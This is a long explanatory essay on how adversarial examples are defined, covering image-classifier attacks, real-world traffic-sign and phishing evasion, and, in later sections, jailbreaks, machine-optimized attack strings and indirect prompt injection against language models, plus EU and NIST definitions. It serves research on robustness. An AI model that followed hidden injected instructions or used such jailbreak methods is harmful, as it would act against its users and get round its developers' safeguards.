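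Under the broad definition, an input designed to cause a mistake is an adversarial example even if the model classifies it correctly. If an attacker alters 1,000 images and the model misclassifies 300, its error rate on adversarial examples is 30%. The narrow definition requires misclassification, so only those 300 would count, and the error rate would be 100% for this model and any other that made at least one mistake. Robust accuracy avoids this problem by measuring the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under every attack.

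The broad definition depends heavily on the attacker's intention. Two people could take identical photographs of a bagged apple, one to fool a model and the other to sell fruit, and only the first would be an adversarial example. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) accept this consequence in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. In their view, an adversarial example matters because an adversary supplied it, and the example itself needs no special properties.

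### Five kinds of attacker freedom

If the adversary is what matters, anyone making a claim about security has to describe the adversary. Gilmer and colleagues ask whether the attacker wants any error or a particular one, how much the attacker knows about the model, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first. They also ask what inputs the attacker can submit, and distinguish five answers.

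| Kind of input | Who picks the starting point | What the attacker has to keep | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Chance | A person can't tell the changed input from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Chance | The same content, such as the same person in the picture | Pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | It looks or sounds like a real input | Hidden command to a voice assistant |
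| Content-constrained input | The attacker | It carries some kind of content or still does its job | Spam |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone |

In the boxing scenario, someone streams a pay-per-view match to people who haven't paid, and a model compares streams with the original to catch copies. The pirate can crop the picture, put a wide border around it or film a television screen. The viewers will notice the changes, but they want the pirate to succeed and only care about following the fight.

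In the voice assistant scenario, the attacker plays a sound, perhaps in a voicemail or a television advertisement, that makes a device in someone's home unlock the security system. The sound must not make anybody in the room suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues admit that this requires assuming that the device does not confirm the command aloud and that somebody is listening. If nobody is home, the attack is unconstrained because the attacker can play any noise.

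A spammer can send any message that delivers the advertisement, and a malware author can send any program that does the intended damage. Spammers sometimes create an image of text from scratch to get past the filter. Such an image has no meaningful perturbation size, because there is no original to measure from.

A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything. The thief still needs a physical object to hold up to the camera, but Gilmer and colleagues treat physical limits separately because such limits can apply to any of the five kinds.

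They looked for a real product that somebody would attack with indistinguishable changes and found none. Many attackers would benefit from a less noticeable change, since they could deny the attack more easily or use it for longer, but they could switch to an obvious one if the subtle version failed. One candidate from the literature was a license plate altered so that a traffic camera misreads it while a police officer sees nothing odd. However, people can review the camera's photographs, so a driver would do better with a spray meant to overexpose the plate in any photograph.

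### Hard cases under both definitions

The table applies the two definitions to seven cases. For the narrow definition, it assumes a fixed budget.

| Case | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Apple photographed in a mesh bag | No, because there is no original image | Yes, because the photographer set out to fool the model |
| Conspicuous sticker on a stop sign | Depends on the norm | Yes |
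| Ordinary photo that the model happens to misread | No, because the model never got it right | No, unless an attacker picks it out and submits it |
| Failed attack | No | Yes |
| Random noise that causes an error | Yes, if it is within the budget | Only if someone added it to cause an error |
| Meaningless image that gets a confident label | No, because it has no correctly classified original | Yes, if someone made it to fool the model and a confident answer counts as a mistake |
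| Perturbed image that people misread too | Yes, if its true label is unchanged | Yes |

A sticker changes a small share of the pixels by a large amount, so it can be within an L0 limit but far outside an L-infinity one. Gilmer and colleagues think the conspicuous stickers that another group put on stop signs could count as small perturbations only in the L0 sense.

Whether the misread photo counts as an adversarial example depends on what "designed" means. Gilmer and colleagues count it because an adversary supplied the input, although choosing an existing picture isn't designing one in the everyday sense. Goodfellow's apple is a similar case, because he arranged for an unusual picture but did no computing. If selection counts, any model with a test error above zero has adversarial examples that an attacker can find among its test errors.

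The narrow definition includes some errors caused by random noise, which the broad definition excludes because the noise wasn't designed to cause a mistake. The narrow definition's formula requires only a small change and a wrong label, so accidental errors qualify, though Goodfellow's 2014 phrase "intentionally worst-case" would exclude them. Such errors are rare in practice, because random noise no larger than an attacker's perturbation almost never causes a mistake.

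Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed in 2015 that networks give confident labels to images that people can't recognize as anything. If a model has to pick one of ten animals for a picture of static, no answer is right, so it is hard to call any of them a mistake. If the model can decline to answer, a confident "cheetah" is clearly wrong. Unlocking a phone in response to a meaningless pattern is also clearly wrong, because the right answer was "not the owner".

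The clearest example of people misreading perturbed images comes from Elsayed and colleagues, who showed viewers images under a time limit. In one picture, the hurried viewers often mistook a spider for a snake. Viewers without a time limit generally still saw the original objects, so the networks and the hurried viewers were both wrong. If the unhurried viewers had also seen different objects, nobody could have said whether the images had fooled them or had become pictures of those objects. Elsayed and colleagues say that research on fooling people without a time limit will need a better source of truth than human labels.

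### The argument that small-perturbation defenses don't address real threats

Gilmer and colleagues examined more than fifty papers on defenses against small perturbations, a field that often presents its work as security research. Nearly all of these papers assume that the attacker is given a random input and can change it only by a limited amount, as measured by some norm. Gilmer and colleagues argue that this setup has little to do with real threats.

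Attackers usually have easier options than subtle changes to an input. The most common example in the literature is a stop sign with a subtle pattern that makes a self-driving car misread it. Making the pattern takes expertise, and it may not work on the car's actual model. Knocking the sign over takes no expertise and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some pedestrians wear shirts with road signs on them, so designers must build cars that handle missing and false signs anyway. The pattern's one advantage is that human drivers still see the sign, so nobody comes to repair it.

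Attackers who need to fool a model have no reason to keep their changes small. Malware authors can rewrite any part of a program as long as it still works, and some already encrypt the harmful part and vary the code that decrypts it. Papers on defending malware detectors instead limit how many of the detector's input features an attacker may change. A malware author cares about these features only when changing them helps the program evade detection.

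A norm limit is also a poor model of an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. Hardly anybody will notice if the attacker shifts a photograph sideways by one pixel, but for most images this change is large in every norm. The limits in the papers therefore rule out a change that a real attacker could make.

Some attacks need no perturbation. In the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every defense that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed is vulnerable to this attack because each has some test error, and many defenses increase that error. An attacker who submits random test images needs about 16 tries on average to find an error in the most robust CIFAR-10 model and about 200 in the best ordinary model.

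People without training in machine learning do something similar. Gilmer and colleagues collected tweets about "Not Hotdog", a phone app that labels pictures as hot dog or not. Users had fooled it with pictures of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

The test set attack works only for an attacker who can use any error. A pirate who wants to show tonight's boxing match has to get that match past the filter, so an error on some other video doesn't help. Someone who wants to post any offensive picture on a social network has many to choose from, although the site may ban the account after the first attempt.

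The last premise is that robustness within a norm doesn't carry over to other changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its L-infinity budget of 0.3. They let the attacker make any change that left the digit clearly readable, which they approximated by protecting every pixel within two steps, along rows and columns, of a bright pixel (value above 0.7). The attack could change every other pixel, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

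They also tried drawing a line across the image in a random direction. This attack uses no information about the network except its answers, and it needed a median of 6 tries to cause an error.

The adversarially trained model scored zero against the background attack, so the training gave no protection. Raising the training budget wouldn't help, because a budget wide enough to include such large background changes would also include images of other digits, and a model can't correctly give them all the same label. The attack is unusually easy to automate on MNIST because the backgrounds are plain black. For photographs, the attacker might have to mark out the background by hand.

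Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, unless we know the attacker's limits, higher robust accuracy has no clear relation to security. They would count higher test error as a loss of security until someone shows otherwise. They ask researchers either to describe a realistic attacker, ideally one taken from a real system, or to give another reason for studying small perturbations. As a more practical test, they suggest that researchers list several families of changes that preserve an image's content, train on some, and test on the rest.

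### Replies to the argument

Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, also says in a lecture that real attacks will not stay within a norm limit, but he defends the limit as a way to get labels. Testing a model on images outside its dataset requires knowing the right answers, and asking people to label every image is slow and expensive. An image very close to a labeled 7 is almost certainly a 7 too, so it can be given the same label. The limit should therefore be as large as possible without changing any true labels. Goodfellow says it is a common misconception that the limit is meant to keep changes invisible, since he would test on every possible image if he could label them.

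This is a good reason to use a norm limit if the labels carry over to nearby inputs, but Tramèr's and Bartoldson's groups found that they sometimes don't. Gilmer and colleagues accept the labeling argument but point out that the labeled neighborhoods cover only a small fraction of all possible inputs.

Another reply is that small perturbations are worth studying as basic research. Goodfellow compares them to drosophila, the fruit flies that geneticists study because they are convenient. In a footnote to the joint paper, he adds that such research can reveal general weaknesses of deep networks and may later help security. His co-authors don't dispute this. They would like the work to be presented as a contribution to machine learning, and they agree that errors are worth removing however people find them.

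The basic-research case is strongest if solutions carry over to other problems. Goodfellow had hoped that a simple method would do well both within the norm limit and on inputs that are harder to test. In 2018 he called the outcome disappointing, because the best defenses were trained directly on the measure used to evaluate them and did not protect against inputs beyond the limit. He suggested looking for less direct methods, such as label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less than certain of the right label.

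Goodfellow also disagrees with his co-authors about what makes a model easy to attack. According to the main text, a classifier that is wrong on a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack. In a subsection of his own, he replies that the volume is irrelevant in most cases. FGSM produces one altered image for each starting image. Together these images take up no volume, but most undefended networks get nearly all of them wrong. An attacker can exploit these errors easily because they are predictable.

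Goodfellow thinks it matters more for security whether errors are easy to find, transfer to other models and happen every time. Between two models with the same volume of errors, he would prefer the one that is less confident when it is wrong. He would also prefer a model with some randomness in its answers, so that it doesn't repeat the same mistake on the same input.

This view suggests a way to weigh test errors against errors under attack. Suppose a share p of all inputs comes from attackers. A model's expected accuracy is then

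(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × accuracy under attack.

In the CIFAR-10 results of Robey's group, ordinary training gave 94.38% accuracy on clean images and 1.25% under attack, and adversarial training gave 84.38% and 47.07%. Adversarial training loses 10 points on clean images and gains 45.82 under attack, so it is more accurate overall when attacks make up more than 10/55.82, or about 18%, of the inputs. Goodfellow reproduces a similar comparison for ImageNet, where a variant of adversarial training becomes worthwhile if attackers supply at least 7.1% of the inputs. Another robust model in that comparison is never the best choice, whatever share of the inputs attackers supply.

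The calculation assumes that attackers are equally common whichever model the developer chooses. Goodfellow notes that a weaker model may attract more of them, which would favor the robust model. But the measured accuracy under attack is only an upper bound, and an attacker who ignores the norm limit can reduce accuracy further.

### Unrestricted adversarial examples

Two months after the joint paper's date, some of Goodfellow's colleagues joined him in proposing a contest without any limit on the input. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, chose the task of telling birds from bicycles, because people can do it reliably and ordinary models already get clean test images right. The model answers "bird", "bicycle" or declines to answer. The contest rules are as follows:

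1. Defenders publish their model in full, including the trained parameters. It may decline to answer on at most 20% of a private set of clean images and has to get the rest right.
2. Attackers submit any image they like, from any source.
3. Several people look at the image. It is valid only if they all agree that it clearly shows a bird, or that it clearly shows a bicycle.
4. The attacker wins if the model confidently gives the other answer. One such error breaks the defense.
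5. The first defense to survive 90 days wins half of the prize money.

Under these rules, nobody has to assume that a changed image keeps its label, because people judge every submission. Judging takes human labor, so the proposal limits each team to ten attacks a day. Meaningless images can't win, since the judges would not agree on a label for them. A model can also pass by declining to answer whenever an image looks strange. Brown's group accepts this because they want to eliminate confident mistakes.

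The organizers first ran a warm-up with fixed attacks. Two used the model's answers to search for small changes, and a third tried many rotations and shifts. The organizers expected some uninteresting solutions that would work only against these attacks. Each score in the table is the model's accuracy on the 80% of images where it was most confident, as listed on the contest's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*.

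| Model | Date | Clean | Rotation and shift | L-infinity attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Entry by Zhang and Li | January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Entry by Qin and Uesato | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last entry appeared to solve the warm-up. According to the page, the organizers are checking it and preparing to launch the full contest. The page lists no results from a contest in which attackers can submit any image. The perfect scores therefore concern three known attacks on a two-class task and give little information about such attackers.

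Later work has mostly used "unrestricted" in a weaker sense. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes large, visible changes to an image that cause a misclassification but don't affect what people recognize in it. Gilmer and colleagues would call this a content-preserving perturbation. The organizers give the same reason as the 2018 papers, that a real attacker doesn't have to keep the change invisible.

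Many attacks now use image generators to make pictures that look natural but fool a classifier. *ScoreAdv* (2025) traces this work back to a 2018 method by Zhao, Dua and Singh. They searched a generator's internal codes for one whose image the classifier got wrong, but the picture quality was limited. Newer attacks use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. In *ScoreAdv*, each step also pushes the picture toward the attacker's chosen label. The method then mixes in a noisy copy of a reference image, which presumably keeps the content close to the original.

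Images like these are outside the guarantees of defenses that prove robustness within a norm limit. Goodfellow mentioned in 2018 that generated images, which looked unaltered to people, had already broken such defenses. People who build defenses still tend to test them with norm limits. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, divide adversarial examples into perturbation-based and unrestricted ones, but test their defense only on the first kind because it is "well-defined".

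### What attackers do outside the laboratory

Researchers have tried the stop sign scenario on real cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs, designed without access to the car's model, consistently fooled the sign-reading system of one commercial car in real driving.

A larger test gave much weaker results. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on four car models from best-selling brands in the United States. They designed stickers to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign from public models, then checked whether the cars also missed the signs. Of 30 combinations of sign, method, public model and car, 28 had no effect. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, though some functions of certain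 cars failed every time. On the public models, the stickers worked about as well as the original papers reported, or better, so they weren't badly made.

One likely reason is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its location, however long that takes. A sticker that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while a fake sign has to work only once. Suppose there are ten such moments and they are independent. If a sticker hides the sign 90% of the time, the probability that it works all ten times is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the car detects a fake sign only 10% of the time, the probability that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

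Wang and colleagues found that the success rates of some attacks dropped from a published 50% to 90% or so to 6.6% or less when the evaluation took this memory into account, even with full access to the model. The memory would not help against Gilmer's method, because a car never detects a sign that somebody knocked over before the car arrived.

Phishing is a better place to look for actual attackers, since criminals make many fake login pages and companies use machine learning to catch them. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples, by which they meant the kind that researchers compute.

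They then obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small part of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that attackers have known for decades.

This sample contains only pages near the decision boundary, where the detector had low confidence. An attacker who follows the gradient can keep going until the detector classifies the page as harmless with high confidence, as Biggio's group recommended in 2013, and such a page would not be among the 9,000. Apruzzese and colleagues don't claim to have ruled this out. They write that they "cannot prove it (yet)" when addressing whether real attackers compute gradients.

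Attackers might not bother to compute their attacks. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit. The team in third place used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing and did not compute their attacks. Papers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, but a criminal may care more about the hours of work. Of 88 papers on attacks and defenses in machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars.

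A deployed model is also only one part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The upper layers stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The attacker gets no immediate answer and may not know a model was involved. An attack like Gilmer's random lines, which needs a handful of queries, would be harder there because the attacker couldn't easily see which attempt had worked.

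Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, studied phishing on a much larger scale. They collected about 451,000 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023 and ran them through seven detectors. Most of these compare a page's logo or screenshot with those of known brands. The detectors generally did much worse than in their original tests on selected data.

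The team manually examined 6,000 pages that the detectors had missed. Some pages had no login form, so one stage of the detector had nothing to work on, and others imitated harmless logos. Many used simple visible changes, such as removing the logo or changing its color, and one attacker wrote "facebook" in capitals in a different font.

Ji and colleagues then made their own altered logos, using both visible changes and small computed perturbations. Both badly weakened logo-based detectors, and the computed perturbations often worked on several detectors. Attackers could therefore have succeeded using gradients, but simple changes were enough.

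The researchers in these studies can't always tell which pages are adversarial examples in the broad sense. A phisher may leave out a logo to evade a detector or because they copied the page hastily, and the resulting page looks the same either way. Apruzzese's group blames most of the commercial detector's failures on "natural" changes that its developers couldn't have predicted. Anyone with the original input and the model can check whether an input meets the narrow definition, but applying the broad definition to a page found on the internet requires guessing what its author intended.

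## The definitions applied to language models and in law

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Chatbots are language models that developers train to answer some requests and refuse others. A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to answer a request it was trained to refuse. The broad definition covers jailbreaks if a forbidden answer counts as a mistake. The narrow definition is harder to apply because it requires a starting point, a distance and a true label, and all three may be missing for a chatbot.

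### What a chatbot lacks

An attack on an image classifier needs a starting image because the correct label depends on the image. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack. Researchers adopted norm limits partly to exclude such replacements. But if a chatbot must never explain how to build a bomb, the rule applies whatever the user writes, so the attacker has no original text to stay close to.

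Distance is harder to measure in text than in images because text is discrete. A pixel can change by 1/255, but there is nothing halfway between two words. Changing "with" to "without" in "take this medicine with food" reverses the advice, while replacing most of the words in the sentence can preserve its meaning. Yet the reversal is the smaller change by a count of changed words, the nearest equivalent of the L0 norm. For images one can usually set a limit on the change that is small enough to keep the true label the same, but in text changing even one word can change the label.

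A chatbot's reply also has no single correct label. A request for a poem has countless good answers, so developers can't compare the reply with a stored one and need another rule for what counts as a failure. In work on jailbreaks, the failure is usually an answer of a forbidden kind. In work on rewording, it is a change in the answer when the meaning of the request stays the same.

### Judging whether an answer is forbidden

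Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, applied the term "adversarial example" to inputs that make a language model produce harmful output, not just a misclassification. Their formal version needs no original input. If Gen(X) is the text that the model writes in response to X, the attack succeeds when

isToxic(Gen(X)) = true.

The function isToxic checks the text for words on a list. The researchers call this an extremely simplistic definition of toxicity and chose it because a computer can apply it. Many chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same input can succeed once and fail the next time. For such models, the researchers suggest counting an input as adversarial only if the probability of a toxic answer exceeds some threshold. In their experiments, they switched the randomness off.

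A word list can't detect dangerous instructions written in polite language, so most researchers now use another language model to judge the answers. This makes the judge part of the definition of success. Rando and colleagues list several ways it can go wrong. Many judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. If 50 of 100 attacks get a reply but only 10 replies are harmful, the measured success rate is 50% instead of 10%.

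The opposite error can occur when the defense resembles the judge. Suppose a judge recognizes 80 of 100 harmful answers, and a developer uses the same model to block harmful answers before they reach the user. The filter blocks those 80 and lets the other 20 through. The judge doesn't recognize any of the 20 as harmful, so the attack's measured success rate is zero.

People are better judges than models, but someone without expertise can't easily tell whether a page of bomb-making instructions would work.

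A judge does the same job as the labelers in the error-region test. The score alone is not enough, because a chatbot that refuses every request never gives a forbidden answer. Researchers also have to measure whether a defense leaves the chatbot useful, and no fixed test set can fully measure this because people use chatbots for so many purposes.

### Changing the answer by rewording the request

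The other replacement for the true label keeps more of the narrow definition. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) looked for the smallest rewording of a programming task that makes a model write a different program. Their concern is an ordinary programmer who happens to choose one word instead of another, not an attacker.

They took 900 tasks that ask for a Java program and tested each as follows:

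1. Replace one or more words with words that a standard table of word similarities lists as close to them. This gave 236 rewordings per task on average.
2. Sort the rewordings by their distance from the original.
3. Ask the model for a program for the original task and then for each rewording, starting with the nearest.
4. Run each new program on automatically generated test data, and stop when its results differ from those of the first program.

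Because text is discrete, the method reports both a distance to failure and a safe distance. If the rewordings of a task lie at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and the program first changes at 0.6, the distance to failure is 0.6 and the safe distance is 0.3. For images, the two distances would be the same. The gap was small in the experiments. For Gemini Pro 1.0, the average distance to failure was 0.53 and the average safe distance was 0.50, measured between numerical representations of the texts.

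On average, the nearest rewording that changed the program replaced two to three words. The descriptions averaged about 17 words for textbook tasks and 25 for real ones. Models were less robust on complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multi-threading.

The figure of two to three words depends on how distance is measured, much as an image's nearest error depends on the norm. Paul and colleagues sorted the rewordings by ten measures of similarity. Under nine of them, the first failure had 2.0 to 2.7 changed words on average. Under the tenth, which counts word edits, the average was 1.1 to 1.4, depending on the model, so for each model one changed word was enough for more than half of the tasks. Under one measure, which uses a model trained to rate similarity of meaning, the difference between Gemini Pro and the other three models was statistically significant. Two measures could not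 distinguish any of the models.

A changed program isn't necessarily a mistake. This is the prediction-change test, since it compares the new program with the model's own first program. The test is reliable only if the first program was right and the rewording kept the task the same, and neither is certain here. Sometimes the first changed program was closer to the reference solution than the last unchanged one, so the rewording may have corrected an error.

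The replacement words can also change the task. In the paper's example, the second-closest word to "write" is "read", and one rewording asks for a program "to replace a specified protagonist while another character". Paul and colleagues kept such sentences deliberately, because users make mistakes too. But if the task of writing a list to a file is reworded to reading it, a good model should produce a different program. The distances therefore probably understate how much a prompt must be reworded before a model makes a real error.

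The experiment tested Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon, which are several generations old, so it is better evidence about the measure than about current programming assistants.

### Five kinds of input, sorted

Attacks on language models differ in how much of the narrow definition they preserve. The table adds innocent rewording for comparison.

| Case | Starting point | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
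|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-optimized string added to a request | A request that the model refused | Only with a limit on the string, and if refusing was the correct answer | Yes |
| Persuasive ordinary prose | None needed | No | Yes |
| Perturbed image given to a model that reads images | The original image | Yes, if the change is within the budget and the answer is clearly wrong | Yes |
| Instructions hidden in a document | The document without them | Doubtful, because no agreed distance applies | Yes |
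| Innocent rewording that changes a program | The original task description | Yes, if the first program was right and the meaning is the same | No, because nobody wanted an error |

A computer finds machine-optimized strings by searching for ones that work, and the results are often meaningless to people. Carlini and colleagues tested two earlier search methods, allowing each to change up to 30 tokens. This limit is a kind of budget, but it restricts the string's length and not its meaning. The more successful method produced toxic output in up to 84% of attempts on GPT-2, which had no safety training, and 61% on LLaMA. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to avoid harmful output, the rate was only 8%.

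The low figure for Vicuna is weak evidence that it is safe, because the search methods also failed when Carlini and colleagues tested them on cases where they knew a successful input existed.

Altered images worked much better on models that read both images and text, because a computer can adjust pixels gradually. The researchers could make the open-source models of the time produce toxic text, and they guessed that better searches over text would work as well.

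A jailbreak in ordinary prose, such as a story or an appeal to sympathy, has no perturbation size to measure. Its writer is usually the chatbot's own user, who has nobody to hide it from, so Gilmer and colleagues would call it an unconstrained input. According to Rando and colleagues, human experts writing by hand still find stronger attacks on language models than automated searches do. For image classifiers, automated searches find stronger attacks than human experts do.

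Hidden instructions come from a third party, as when a person asks an assistant to summarize a web page and the page contains text telling the assistant to do something else. Researchers call this an indirect prompt injection. The author of the page may need to keep the text inconspicuous, which a jailbreaker doesn't. Success is also easier to define than for jailbreaks, because it can be judged by whether the assistant did something its user never asked for, such as sending an e-mail. The true label therefore has a fairly clear counterpart here, but the distance doesn't.

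The broad definition also has a hard case, in which a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the chatbot to repeat it. The user intentionally gets a forbidden output but learns nothing new from it. Rando and colleagues note that there is no accepted standard for which inputs count as valid attacks. Some researchers also allow attackers to retrain the model or remove parts of it. Neither definition covers this, because the attacker changes the model and not just its input.

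### The argument over measuring progress

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues complained that defenses against small perturbations had little to do with real attackers. Most research on language models has since dropped limits on perturbation size, and critics now complain about measurement instead. *Position* argues that problems in the field have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Carlini, one of its four authors, also helped propose the 2018 contest in which attackers could submit any image.

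A chatbot's developer doesn't have that contest's human judges or its task with two clear answers. Many leading models also run only on their companies' servers, and the companies can change the models without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat an experiment on the same model.

Rando and colleagues set out several opposing views. One is that the field is finally studying real security problems, and that researchers rightly chose not to set artificial limits on text, such as a maximum length. Another is that a chatbot's task is easier than a classifier's, because a classifier has to recognize guacamole but never call a cat guacamole, while a chatbot only has to withhold certain information in every context. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts, which makes it hard even to define what the chatbot must never produce.

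They also concede that newer models may be harder to attack than older ones. But they object that this may be progress in the average case, while most models still produce harmful output under a determined attack. The paper's argument therefore doesn't fully support its full title, which denies that the field is making any progress.

They recommend that each paper state its purpose. An attack meant to expose a real danger can be valuable even when nobody can define "harmful" exactly. For scientific understanding, they prefer small formal problems like the norm-limited one for images. The rewording study poses such a problem, and its difficulties show that formal problems for text still need someone to check that the meaning has stayed the same.

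### What the official texts mean by the term

The EU's AI Act uses the broad definition. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists the duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and law enforcement. Paragraph 5 calls for measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it also calls "adversarial examples" or "model evasion". OpenAI used almost the same wording in 2017. Paragraph 5 does not mention an original input or a limit on how much it can be changed.

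The Act treats such inputs as a matter of cybersecurity, under paragraph 5. Paragraph 4, on robustness, concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when a system interacts with people. Machine-learning researchers generally use "robustness" for both kinds of problem. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns distribution shift. Paragraph 5 covers adversarial perturbations, and accidental ones would come under paragraph 4.

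The duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed their original start date of August 2, 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Article 15 covers a chatbot only as part of a high-risk system. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which the amendment did not postpone.

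The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stays closer to the narrow definition. Its voluntary guidance, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample" that causes "misclassification or misbehavior" once a model is in use. "Modified" implies that there was an original sample, so Goodfellow's apple in a mesh bag would not qualify, because he didn't modify an existing one. The main text adds that the adversarial example is similar to the original and that the perturbation is often minimal, so a small change is typical but not required.

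Vassilev and colleagues list evasion, the attack that uses adversarial examples, only under predictive AI, meaning systems such as classifiers. They classify attacks on chatbots separately, although "misbehavior" could include a chatbot's forbidden answer. Under generative AI, they define a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user to get around restrictions on its output, and an indirect prompt injection as an attack through outside material that the model reads. Under the broad definition, both would be adversarial examples, and the category of evasion would have to include attacks on generative AI.

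A narrow definition would change EU law less than one might expect. Suppose a job applicant hides instructions in a résumé to get a better score from a hiring system. The résumé is an adversarial example under the present wording but probably would not be under a narrow definition, and the system's provider could then address adversarial examples by reporting robust accuracy within a norm bound. But paragraph 5 opens with a general duty to resist unauthorized third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its output, which would probably still cover the applicant's conduct.

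The Act's wording also avoids a difficulty that the researchers had with phishing pages. It requires a provider to prepare its system's defenses for inputs that someone might design, but not to prove what the sender of any particular input intended.

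## What small-perturbation errors show about unfamiliar data

The AI Act treats deliberate attacks and ordinary faults as separate problems, but many researchers suspect they have a common cause. A network that classifies a photograph correctly but can be fooled by a tiny change to it may also do badly on photographs that differ from its training data by accident, because of a new camera or bad weather. Researchers call a difference between the data a model is used on and the data it was trained on a distribution shift.

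The argument has three steps:

1. A small change that leaves an image's true label alone can change the network's answer.
2. The network must therefore rely on features of the image that people don't use.
3. Those features may be missing or misleading in other data, so accuracy on the test set overstates how well the network will do there.

There is little doubt that small changes to an image can change a network's answer without altering the true label. Attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range fool ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on nearly every image, and people can still recognize the original object in most of the attacked images.

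It is less certain that small-perturbation errors come from the features a network has learned. They might also come from flaws unrelated to any pattern in the data, such as dents in the decision boundary from fitting a few odd training images. In that case, fixing the flaws might remove the errors, and the errors would be little evidence of how the network handles other data.

### Fragile features that predict the label

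*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that really predict the label. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to average zero over the data. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation of each image within the budget.

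Suppose y × f(x) averages 0.8 for a feature that measures the shape of an animal's ears and 0.3 for one that measures a faint texture in its fur. If an attacker can lower either value by 0.5, the ear feature still averages 0.3, but the texture feature averages −0.2 and points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call the texture a useful, non-robust feature, or a fragile one for short. Ordinary training favors any feature that predicts the label, including the texture.

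They tested whether attacks use such features as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Perturb each training image slightly until the network gives it some other chosen label, so that a dog, say, becomes a "frog".
3. Store the perturbed image with the new label. To a person, it is a picture of a dog with the wrong label.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

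The new network learned a good deal about real frogs from the perturbations, which it would not have done if they exploited only accidental flaws in the first network.

| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed toward a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed toward a label set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

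The last row is the most informative, although its numbers are the lowest. Suppose the rule labels every dog "frog" and every frog "horse". The new network can learn that things shaped like frogs are horses, or that images with the fragile features of a frog are frogs. The two lessons give different answers for a real frog. The network's answers were right 43.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing, so it often relied on the fragile features even though visible shapes also predicted the training labels.

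The explanation also accounts for attacks that work on several networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the relabeled images. The kinds that learned most from these images were also the easiest to fool with attacks made for the original network.

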